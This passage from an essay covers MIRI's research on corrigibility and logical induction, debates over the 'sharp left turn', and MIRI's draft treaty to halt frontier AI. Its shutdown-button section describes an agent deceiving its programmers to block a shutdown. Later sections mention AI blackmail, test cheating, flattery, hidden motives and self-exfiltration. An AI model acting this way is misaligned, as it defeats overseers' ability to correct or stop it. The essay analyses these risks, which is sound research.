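The obvious formula scores the agent on its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and rewards it for shutting down if somebody does. Let *p* be the probability of a press, *v* the value the agent expects from its normal goal, and *c* the reward for shutting down. The agent's expected score is then

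(1 − *p*) × *v* + *p* × *c*

For illustration, suppose an agent gets 100 points (*v*) from its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button and 10 points (*c*) if someone does, and the chance of a press (*p*) is 50%. It expects 55 points if it leaves the programmers alone. If it can give up 5 points of its normal goal to deceive them and cut the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 86.5, so it deceives them. If *c* is 200 instead, the agent expects 150 points if it does nothing and 189.5 if it gives up 5 points to make a press 90% likely, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved that whenever such manipulative actions are available, a low enough reward for shutdown makes the agent prevent the press and a high enough one makes it cause the press.

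Setting *c* at exactly 100 removes both incentives, because the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. But an agent that doesn't care about the button also has no reason to put any resources into maintaining it or building one into its successors, so the fourth condition is still a problem. The researchers could not show that any proposal met all five conditions, and they left the problem "wide-open".

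MIRI's 2015 paper "Corrigibility" explains why a penalty for deception would not help. The agent would still want to influence its programmers, so it would look for ways that the penalty's definition of deception had missed. Even if it never found one, the programmers would have built a machine that was searching for a way around them.

This work gives an engineer a list of conditions to check a design against and an explanation of why some natural fixes fail. It does not provide a working formula, or a method for putting one into a modern AI system, whose goals emerge from training rather than from a line of code. The researchers also assume in their model that programmers can define a safe shutdown, though they call this assumption unrealistic. They studied the shutdown button as a small version of the problem, not as a design for real agents. They hoped that solving it would teach them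 how to make an agent that stayed correctable as it gained new options, but they did not solve it.

### Logical induction

MIRI had more success with logical uncertainty. In July 2016 it said that it would soon announce "a major breakthrough" on the problem, and in September, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) published *Logical Induction*.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logic. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never worked the digit out. But real reasoners haven't worked most things out, and to predict what a program will do, or what it will itself conclude tomorrow, an AI needs sensible probabilities for facts it could in principle calculate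 but hasn't.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the prices didn't reflect some pattern in mathematics, a trader who noticed it could keep making money from it, so the prices have to reflect every pattern that an efficiently computable strategy could exploit.

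The researchers proved that an algorithm meeting this standard exists and that any such algorithm has many good properties. A logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7. Its beliefs become consistent in the limit. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, a small step towards an agent that can trust a smarter successor. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the result the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

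Engineers still can't use logical induction. The researchers call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to work on a particular question. The researchers also proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a date by which a logical inductor will give it a probability close to 1. With such a program, anyone could find out whether a statement had a proof by waiting until that date and checking whether its probability was still low, and no program can do that for every statement. More importantly, logical induction is about what to believe. It doesn't give an AI a particular goal, or keep a goal in place as the AI becomes more capable.

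### What MIRI's leaders concluded

By the time it announced the breakthrough, MIRI had decided to spend about half its research time on a second agenda, on machine learning. In 2017 it started a third line of work, which it mostly kept private. Soares hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, but he did think they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought the work might be rescued. Because so little of the work is public, outsiders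 can't tell which of his explanations is right.

This verdict applied to the 2017 project, not to agent foundations, where research continued. The same update highlights new public work by Scott Garrabrant on what an agent is, and by Vanessa Kosoy on how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be wrong.

Yudkowsky gave the bleakest account in June 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he writes that MIRI "tried and failed" to devise a formula that would make an agent accept shutdown without also making it seek shutdown. This was the problem from 2015, still unsolved. He compares making a system corrigible to teaching it the general principles of arithmetic and then getting it to say, as an exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might make the exception hold on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on problems far from those in training.

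Item 42 on the list begins "There's no plan," and Yudkowsky means that nobody in the world has one, including MIRI. He says a civilization that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier, and that he can see large flaws in every candidate. Pope, for one, would dispute Yudkowsky's low opinion of other people's plans, but Yudkowsky's judgment of his own institute is harder to doubt because he had every reason to want its research to succeed.

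A month later Soares estimated that, at the rate of the previous decade, work like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's would take a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as "far too long". He allowed that early breakthroughs might lead quickly to others, or that with fifty people on the work instead of three to six, one of them might find an idea that leads to a solution of the whole problem.

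When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast put AGI nine years away. The strategy update that followed put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that MIRI changed its priorities because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for long enough to find another way.

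### Who still does this research

The update promised continued support for some technical research, but within months MIRI announced that Garrabrant and his colleagues on the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. One of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had no funding yet but was going back to his research. A reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organization that wanted a pause would not pay for the research that the pause was supposed to make time for.

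Much of MIRI's research is now about governance. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions six new papers by its Technical Governance Team, all for a workshop on technical AI governance at a leading machine learning conference. MIRI still does some alignment research. Gretta Duleba, who used to run MIRI's communications team, moved back to technical work after the launch of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. When a commenter on *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* was surprised that MIRI was putting any effort into alignment research, the reply was that it had never stopped.

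Parts of the work have continued outside MIRI. In 2020 MIRI listed Hubinger's writing on alignment proposals and debate among its research, and he is now at Anthropic. Researchers unconnected to MIRI still use the five shutdown conditions, and as of early 2026 they still regarded earlier solutions as partial.

### How much MIRI has conceded

The reply is right about MIRI, which has no workable technical method for keeping a system aligned through a sudden jump in capability. Its leaders have said so repeatedly since 2020.

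MIRI has not, however, asked anyone to rely on the theory it failed to finish. It wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so developers don't have to choose between their current methods and logical induction. MIRI also set itself a strict standard. In 2015 Soares and colleagues wrote that failing to produce corrigible agents seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". Five years later, when Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in their main project, they stopped prioritizing it, and it had not produced a powerful AI that depended on its success.

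In 2022 Soares blamed neglect of the alignment problem, which he summed up as "death by problem not assailed". He did not conclude that the problem is insoluble. MIRI's own effort was small: it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in total in 2020, including the cost of moving its staff during the pandemic.

But neglect is only Soares's diagnosis, and he was much less sure of the cause when he wrote about his own project in 2020. Yudkowsky doubted that more resources would help much. In *AGI Ruin* he predicted that a billion dollars would mostly produce noise, because the field could not recognize real progress. By the 2024 strategy update, both men thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter. That view still treats the problem as soluble, but it is much more pessimistic than saying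 that fifty researchers might solve it. Because only a handful of people worked on the theory, MIRI's failure is weak evidence that nobody could succeed, and it can't show that a larger effort would have succeeded.

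## Whether "you have no plan either" answers the charge

Suppose the reply's factual claim is true and nobody, MIRI included, has a technical method for keeping an AI system aligned through a sudden jump in capability. Whether developers may carry on then depends on the reply's third step, the claim that a flaw shared by every agenda is no reason to abandon any particular one.

### Why a critic's own failure doesn't refute the criticism

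"You have no plan either" is a *tu quoque*, a reply that criticizes the critic instead of answering the criticism. If an accountant who cheats on his own taxes tells a client that a deduction is illegal, the client can call him a hypocrite, but the deduction is still illegal. Here the criticism is that developers' plans fail if a sharp left turn happens. Whether that is true depends on how the plans work and what a jump would do to them, not on whether MIRI has a plan.

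Anyone who replies that no agenda handles a sudden jump also concedes the critics' claim that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's agendas don't handle one. MIRI's failure adds a little to the worry, since it means that one more group looked for a method and didn't find one.

A critic's conduct matters when listeners have to take his word for something. If MIRI's leaders were building superintelligence, people could reasonably doubt that they believed their own warnings. But they aren't building it, and they have published their reasons, which anyone can assess without trusting them.

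### When "you too" is a good answer

Pointing to the critic's own failure is sometimes sensible. A salesman who criticizes a rival's lock because thieves can pick it should expect someone to ask whether thieves can pick his too. He is claiming that his lock is better, and a shared weakness counts against that claim. Similarly, if MIRI had told developers in 2017 to drop gradient descent and adopt its own foundations for AI, "yours don't work either" would have been a complete answer.

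MIRI no longer claims to have a better technical method. It recommends a halt, which would prevent a sharp left turn because nobody would build the system. Governments might never agree to a halt, or might fail to enforce one, but these problems are different from failing to handle a sudden jump in capability, and MIRI's research record is no evidence of them. One version of the reply says a halt is not a technical answer, which is true, but only someone who intends to build the system needs a technical answer.

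Replying "you too" can also show that a standard is impossible to meet. If a driving examiner fails everybody, including the best drivers in the country, a candidate learns nothing about his driving from failing. The version of the reply that calls the critics' standard unfair relies on this idea. But the evidence shows only that no method meets the standard now, not that none ever could. Soares would also settle for far less than certainty, and not building the system would meet the standard.

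The complaint is stronger against the charge's fifth step, which requires anyone building something that could kill everyone to show beforehand that it will not. If this requires proof, developers may never manage it, and Soares and Yudkowsky's view that people should make themselves smarter first implies that nobody will meet the standard for a long time. A standard that nobody can meet for decades is in practice a ban. MIRI openly wants a ban, but anyone who proposes such a standard has to argue that the benefits of a ban outweigh its harms.

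Finally, when every option has the same flaw, that flaw doesn't help people choose among them. If both roads out of a town cross the same weak bridge, the bridge is no reason to prefer either road, but it is a good reason to consider staying home.

The third step of the reply sounds right because it is easy to read as a claim about which technical agenda to choose. If developers must build superintelligence by some agenda, and all the agendas fail equally badly in a sudden jump, then the jump gives them no reason to swap one for another. But the conclusion that they need not change course requires the stronger claim that this shared failing is no reason to give up all the agendas at once. The version that runs "you have nothing better, so we carry on" uses the weaker claim as though it were the stronger one.

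To justify building superintelligence without a plan, a developer would have to show that not building it is impossible or just as dangerous. The usual argument is that others will build it anyway. That may be a good argument, but it depends on what rivals would do, and it would be just as strong or weak if MIRI had a plan.

### Building and not building

The developer proposes to create a system that could escape control, while the critic proposes that nobody create it yet. Only the developer, then, needs a method for aligning the system straight away. Someone must find one before a halt can end safely, but the halt itself doesn't require one.

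Freyenhagen (2024), in *Misinterpreting Negativism*, illustrates the general point with a burning house. A person inside knows that burning alive is bad, which is reason enough to leave, even without knowing what is outside. The comparison is too favorable to MIRI in one respect, because someone in a burning house can see the flames, whereas AI developers and their critics disagree about whether the danger is real.

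A drug regulator is a closer comparison. Suppose a company applies to sell a drug without good evidence that it is safe, and the regulator refuses. It wouldn't help the company to answer that the regulator hasn't discovered a cure either, because the regulator isn't proposing to give anybody anything. It also wouldn't help to point out that every rival drug is just as poorly tested, because the regulator would refuse those too.

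But patients may die while they wait for a treatment, so refusing a drug can also lead to deaths. Regulators recognize this when they accept less evidence for drugs against deadly diseases that have no other treatment. Suppose a disease kills 30 of every 100 untreated patients, and a new drug will either cure all 100 or kill all 100. If the chance that it kills them is 10%, the regulator should expect 10 deaths with the drug and 30 without it. If the chance is 50%, the regulator should expect 50 deaths with the drug, 20 more than without it. Expected deaths are equal when the chance is 30%.

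The regulator can do this calculation without a rival cure, but it needs to know what happens to untreated patients. Critics of AI development likewise don't need an alignment method, but they should give some account of what people would lose if AI's benefits came later. The result also depends heavily on the chance of disaster, so MIRI's leadership will reach a different answer from a developer who thinks disaster unlikely, even if they agree about the benefits.

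The comparison with medicine fails in other ways too, most of which favor the critics. Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that someone else builds the way a patient can refuse a risky drug. After a drug trial goes wrong, researchers can still develop a better drug for other patients, but human extinction would leave no researchers or patients. People whom AI could have saved would die during a delay, which would be terrible, but those who came later could still have the benefits. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight to give people who have not been born yet, and the drug example can't settle the question.

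### What a critic owes

Even people who accept this asymmetry may feel that a critic who offers no alternative is irresponsible. The philosopher Raymond Geuss (2012) examines that feeling in *Must Criticism Be Constructive?* by imagining that an unqualified surgeon has killed his aunt in a routine operation. To criticize the surgeon, Geuss has to say what went wrong and why it was bad. He doesn't have to know what medical care would have kept her alive, and he certainly doesn't have to be able to tell the surgeon how to operate. Those are further conditions, the second stronger than the first, for criticism to be *constructive*.

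MIRI meets both conditions when it addresses governments, since it tells them what would have to change and what they should do about it. It offers a developer's alignment team much less. Geuss expects this difference, because what counts as constructive depends on what the listener is willing to consider. He imagines criticizing the directors of BP for wasting resources and polluting the environment. They could answer that changing their policies would bankrupt them, and that Shell and others would take their place and do the same things. The only remedy might be for companies like BP to stop existing in anything like their present form. The directors would not find this constructive, but Geuss says that "might well be their problem."

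He concludes that demanding constructive criticism can shift the burden of proof, by limiting critics to proposals their targets consider reasonable. Something similar happens when a developer asks MIRI for a better way to build superintelligence. MIRI thinks nobody should build it yet, so it can't offer one without giving up that view.

Geuss also warns against judging a substitute by one narrow function. Chopsticks can replace a fork for eating rice but not for soup, and only for someone who has learned to use them. A halt can't replace an alignment method for making superintelligence safe, but perhaps it can for keeping people alive while nobody knows how to make it safe. The warning applies to MIRI too, because a halt would need governments able and willing to run it.

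The German philosopher Theodor Adorno's criticism of capitalist society inspired many of West Germany's student activists in the 1960s. They largely agreed with him, but they also wanted a positive programme. *Adorno's Politics* (Freyenhagen, 2014) recounts that in December 1968 socialist students handed out leaflets accusing him of being "critical in theory, conformist in practice." Adorno thought that revolution was impossible for the foreseeable future. The closest he came to recommending a way to live was to resist and refuse to join in, and he didn't think even this was free of fault.

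Freyenhagen (2011) defends this position in *Adorno's critique of late capitalism*. On his reading, Adorno held that people in modern society can know what is bad about it without knowing what a good society would be like, and that this knowledge is enough to justify criticism. One objection is that nobody can recognize something as bad without something good to compare it with. In his later article, Freyenhagen answers that something less bad will do for comparison. He also describes a neutral state between bad and good, which amounts to a kind of survival. Similarly, doctors can cure many diseases without knowing what complete well-being would be.

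A halt aims at this middle state, in which people would survive but go without the benefits that developers promise. Still, Adorno's example can't excuse MIRI from every question about what to do. He criticized an entire society, and his opponents complained that nobody could act on what he said. MIRI tells particular governments and companies to do a particular thing, so they are entitled to ask how it would work. Geuss doesn't exempt critics from such questions in every case either. He thinks accepting the demand for constructive criticism can be as irresponsible as mindless destructiveness, and that nobody can settle in advance which attitude is right.

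### Comparing real options with each other

The best argument for making critics discuss alternatives comes from economics. In a 1969 article, Harold Demsetz attacked what he called the "nirvana approach", which judges an existing arrangement inefficient because it falls short of an ideal. His main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, and that the government or some other body not run for profit would have to pay for more. Demsetz replied that studying free enterprise alone could not show whether the government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and then awards the prize to the second.

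Demsetz thought this approach encouraged three mistakes, and a supporter of a halt could make all of them. They would make the "grass is greener" mistake by inferring from the flaws in developers' plans that a halt must be better, the "free lunch" mistake by ignoring the downsides of a halt, and the "people could be different" mistake by relying on governments to keep an agreement more faithfully than they ever do.

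This warning applies to only part of the charge. Nobody needs to study a halt to judge whether developers' plans would fail in a sudden jump. But the charge also recommends that people stop building towards superintelligence, and judging that recommendation requires comparing a halt with those plans.

Demsetz's argument gives developers little support, though. "You have nothing better, so we carry on" favors continued development without assessing the halt that MIRI has proposed. A developer who dismisses a halt because some country might cheat is also measuring a real option against a perfect one. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes a passage in which Demsetz allows people to use an ideal as a yardstick, provided that they measure every practical alternative against it. Here that would mean comparing how likely disaster is under continued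 development and under a halt, given the companies and governments that actually exist.

### The objection that the criticism is too vague

One better answer to the charge than "you too" is that nobody can tell exactly what the critics are warning about. Paul Christiano made this objection in a comment under Soares's 2022 survey. His Alignment Research Center (ARC) had developed the proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, one of the plans that Soares said would fail. Christiano had spent years around MIRI and thought he understood its leaders' position better than almost anyone outside it, but he still found the sharp left turn too vague to use.

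Christiano contrasted it with ARC's own method. ARC's researchers describe a specific way in which an AI's abilities might carry over to situations far from its training, such as having an accurate model of cause and effect, reasoning correctly through longer chains of logic, or continuing to learn by trial and error after its release. They then ask whether a proposed alignment method would still work in that case, and add any gap they find to their list of problems. Christiano said this had turned up some real difficulties but none that looked fatal, and he asked Soares for an example of one that did.

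He also thought Soares had misdescribed the proposal by picturing the decoder as an observer struggling to follow an alien mind. ARC aimed to update the decoder along with the main system, so that developers would start each small step of training with a decoder that had worked one step earlier.

Christiano compared the dispute to one between a cryptographer and a sceptic. The cryptographer finds that an eavesdropper can secretly insert himself between two people exchanging messages, and tries to prevent it. The sceptic calls this a distraction from the real difficulty, which is that security is hard. Christiano accepted that a general pattern can underlie many particular failures. But he thought anyone who has found such a pattern should be able to point to cases of it, and he knew of no alignment strategy that had overcome its specific problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

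John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions Soares had praised, replied that Christiano was assuming the problem is easy to state precisely. If stating it is the hard part, researchers who work only on what they can already describe will keep missing it. This is a fair point about how to do research, but as another commenter observed, people who take Wentworth's approach could spend forever looking for a precise statement of a problem that doesn't exist.

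Christiano has the better case against the survey. If Soares wants to show that a particular method fails, he should be able to say where. Soares's vagueness does less damage to the claim that developers' plans have no answer to a sudden jump, since Shah and colleagues concede much the same about their own plan. It matters most for the claim that a jump is likely enough to plan for, because people can't sensibly estimate the probability of a jump if they can't tell what would count as one. A critic may leave it to developers to show that their system is safe, but he first has to define the danger clearly enough for it to be taken seriously, because otherwise any vague fear could stop any technology.

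Byrnes has since made the idea more specific by tying it to AI that can carry out the whole process of discovery unaided. Researchers can look for that ability in real systems and check whether an AI's motives change as it gains the ability.

### The objection that nothing could refute it

Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI, answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book with an essay that calls their theory unfalsifiable. A LessWrong user, S.K., reposted the essay with replies between its paragraphs.

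Mechanize asks for predictions about weaker systems that people can check now, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a system's motives when its makers trained it to seem friendly. Mechanize answers that people could raise the same doubt about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

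The cookie example leaves out the training. A closer comparison is a coworker whose employer fired everyone who didn't bring cookies. His cookies are probably still safe to eat, but they are weak evidence of how generous he is.

Mechanize also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining each new observation after the fact. This is unfair on one important point, because Soares had already said in 2022 that his theory allowed for well-behaved systems before the jump. In his survey that year, he complained about people who said they would reconsider if language models found ethical questions unusually hard. "My model does not predict that," he wrote, adding that he didn't expect much more advance evidence than people already had.

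This makes the theory consistent, but not very useful. It could be shown to be false if AI became far more capable than people and nothing terrible happened, but by then it would be too late to act on the result. Soares could answer much of Mechanize's complaint by naming the capability thresholds that would change his mind.

An invented example shows how much a model's present behaviour can count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks Soares's view and its rival equally likely, and that a current model has a 90% chance of behaving well in some test if Soares is right and a 95% chance if he is wrong. If the model behaves well, the probability of Soares's view falls only from 50% to about 49%. If it misbehaves, the probability rises to 67%. On these numbers, Soares can reasonably treat bad behaviour as more informative than good, but he can't ignore good behaviour, because ten independent tests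 with good results would lower the probability of his view from 50% to about 37%.

Good behaviour would be irrelevant only if both views predicted it equally, and in that case bad behaviour would be irrelevant too. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the online appendix to their book lists six kinds of misbehaviour in support of their theory, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. If these incidents support the theory, a decline in them as models become more capable must be evidence against it.

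Mechanize goes further and argues that the six examples are evidence against AIs having alien minds, because blackmail and flattery are human vices. S.K. replies that human motives would be little comfort, because aligning AIs that had them could be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism.

Mechanize's most useful argument is against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers get only one try. Mechanize expects a long stretch between AI that is too weak to resist control and AI that could kill everyone. Microsoft has a comparable, intermediate level of power, since no one can simply switch it off, yet it can't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at a similar level, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, developers can watch what goes wrong and correct it, as engineers did with cars and planes.

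That would work for visible faults, but much less well for a system that understood its position and behaved well until it was strong enough to win, which is the possibility S.K. raises. Mechanize answers that nobody has specific evidence of such hidden motives. Mechanize's argument is still a much better answer to the charge than "you have no plan either", because it gives a reason to think that the developers' method could succeed.

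A supporter of MIRI might say that the developers' optimism is untestable too, since nobody can check beforehand whether alignment will hold in a system far more capable than any that exists. This is another *tu quoque*, but a legitimate one, because here people have to choose whether the system gets built, and both options rest on beliefs about the jump that no one can fully test in advance. This shared weakness favours neither side, so the choice has to depend on how plausible each belief is and how much harm would follow if it were wrong.

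## The international halt that MIRI proposes

MIRI asks governments to enforce its halt everywhere at once, a position it came to late. Its reason is that a ban that bound only cautious developers would leave the work to less cautious ones.

### How MIRI changed its mind

In his July 2022 survey, Soares thought the chance of an agreement among the leading AI companies had passed in about 2015. He wrote that worldwide coordination by governments "can't be done", but he encouraged people to prove him wrong and suggested they practise on pandemics. Covid-19 had just been a warning to the world, so governments that would be able to coordinate on AI later should be able to prepare for the next pandemic now.

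He also argued that even if governments agreed, officials couldn't tell a real solution to the alignment problem from a bad one, and that the cost of building an unaligned AGI would still fall every year, making it harder to prevent. He concluded that people would still need technical solutions.

Eighteen months later, MIRI made an international agreement its first objective. The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* attributes MIRI's pessimism about research and its new hope in governments to events in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and the public and policymakers were more receptive. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs in a *TIME* article, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing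 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum, which MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon attended, by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

MIRI still did not expect a halt. Its update describes such policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us" and rates every other known plan as even less likely to work. In a dissenting note, Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, said she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She has been right about the timing so far, since those three years are nearly over and no government has agreed to a halt.

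In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected the usual legislative bargaining to make any weaker request useless. It thought policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they believed that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research. But it has never asked for a permanent ban, and it thinks it would be a tragic waste if people never built superintelligence.

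### The Off Switch

MIRI also has a proposal for governments that are not ready to halt anything. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), its Technical Governance Team asks them to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI work worldwide if they ever decide to. For example, they would need to know where the world's AI chips are and how to check what those chips are doing. They would also have to agree on who could order a stop.

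This machinery would take months or longer to build, so governments that waited for an emergency before starting would probably be too late. A government could also want it without sharing MIRI's view of the danger. Even if it expects AI to stay under control, it might worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the same monitoring would help with that.

The team describes three stages in using the switch. The first is an emergency response, perhaps to an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that might last for decades. The team thinks emergency measures would not be enough without the moratorium, because the field needs time to learn how to proceed safely. It acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits, and is "not a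 complete strategy". The team mostly leaves open how AI development would resume.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less keen on building the switch first. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book, advises against smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late. This fits Soares's argument about the sharp left turn. If AI systems behave well until their capabilities jump, the event that would alarm governments enough to press the switch may never happen, or may be the catastrophe itself.

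### The draft agreement and who would join it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support, but includes no provisions for enforcement.

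A month later, four members of MIRI's governance team published a detailed example of how a ban could work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with a commentary that cites precedents from arms control.

The United States and China would lead the halt, since most frontier AI development happens in these two countries and neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore try to bring in nearly every other country. Members could own and make AI chips under supervision, while countries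 that stayed out would normally be unable to buy the chips or the equipment for making them.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body beneath it would track chips, review training runs and propose rule changes. The draft on the book's website spreads power more widely, with a council of fifteen that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decides most matters by majority vote.

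### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues propose that the agreement limit the amount of computation used to train an AI. Limiting what the AI can do would be ideal, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in 2025.

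The table gives the rules for training a new model and how long each amount of training would take on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Size of the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed | Up to about a week | Up to about 3 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | A week to 2 years | 3 hours to 12 days |
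| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions | More than 2 years | More than 12 days |

The upper limit is deliberately below the amount of training compute that several developers had already used. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be fatal, so Scher and colleagues chose a level they considered safe with the methods of 2025, with some room for those methods to improve. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap warships they had already built. The lower limit is meant to exempt hobbyists, since few people would accidentally use as much compute as 16 H100s provide in a week.

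Further training of an existing model has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Although the agreement can't eliminate these models, it can stop people from training them into more capable ones.

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the maximum allowed and a sixth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Training would take about six days on 1,000 H100s. The chips would have to be in a facility that the Technical Body monitors. Before training began, the company's government would report the run and hand over all the code, an estimate of the total computation, and supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only approved techniques, and both would have to agree in writing, even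 if the company were from a third country. During training, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and it could stop the run if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

The agreement would forbid the company from instead spending the same 5 × 10²³ FLOP to improve a model it already had. It would also forbid training a new model three times as large, unless the Technical Body granted an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

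The company could also try to avoid all this by training on 16 H100s in its own office, where no inspector would come. The year-long run would break the rules but might escape notice. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of this kind because an illegal run at that speed would take two years to reach even the upper limit.

### Finding and watching the chips

A limit on training works only if inspectors can find the computers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, compares that much computing power to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as companies already use rented computers in distant data centres. But they would have to tell the Technical Body where the chips were and get its approval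 before moving them.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need heavy power lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Inspectors would therefore start with the largest. The articles give countries 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, but in an appendix the drafters expect the search for the smallest ones to take two years, which seems more realistic. They also estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China, which makes the count harder.

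New chips are easier to follow than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to the data centre. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors would monitor that too if China joined the halt.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. With current methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so a facility with slow connections between its chips could run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power use and rerun work that the owner had declared. If they still couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn those chips off.

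Under the draft, a country must allow challenge inspections of suspected secret sites within 24 hours, and must accept up to 20 a year. But the Executive Council has to approve every inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this, Scher and colleagues rely on other methods, including each side's spies and satellites, and offers of asylum to whistleblowers. The version on the book's website would let a majority of the fifteen council members approve an inspection. That would remove the veto, but it might make the United States and China, the two most important members, less willing to join.

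### Limits on research

The most controversial part of the agreement is its ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too, but they don't think the limits on training would last without it. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI, and by one estimate the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling anyone.

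Progress could be faster than that. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match existing AI abilities might be falling 60-fold each year. If so, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take little more than a year.

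The research ban is meant to address Soares's old objection that building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year. It would cover research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would ban some of this work outright and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

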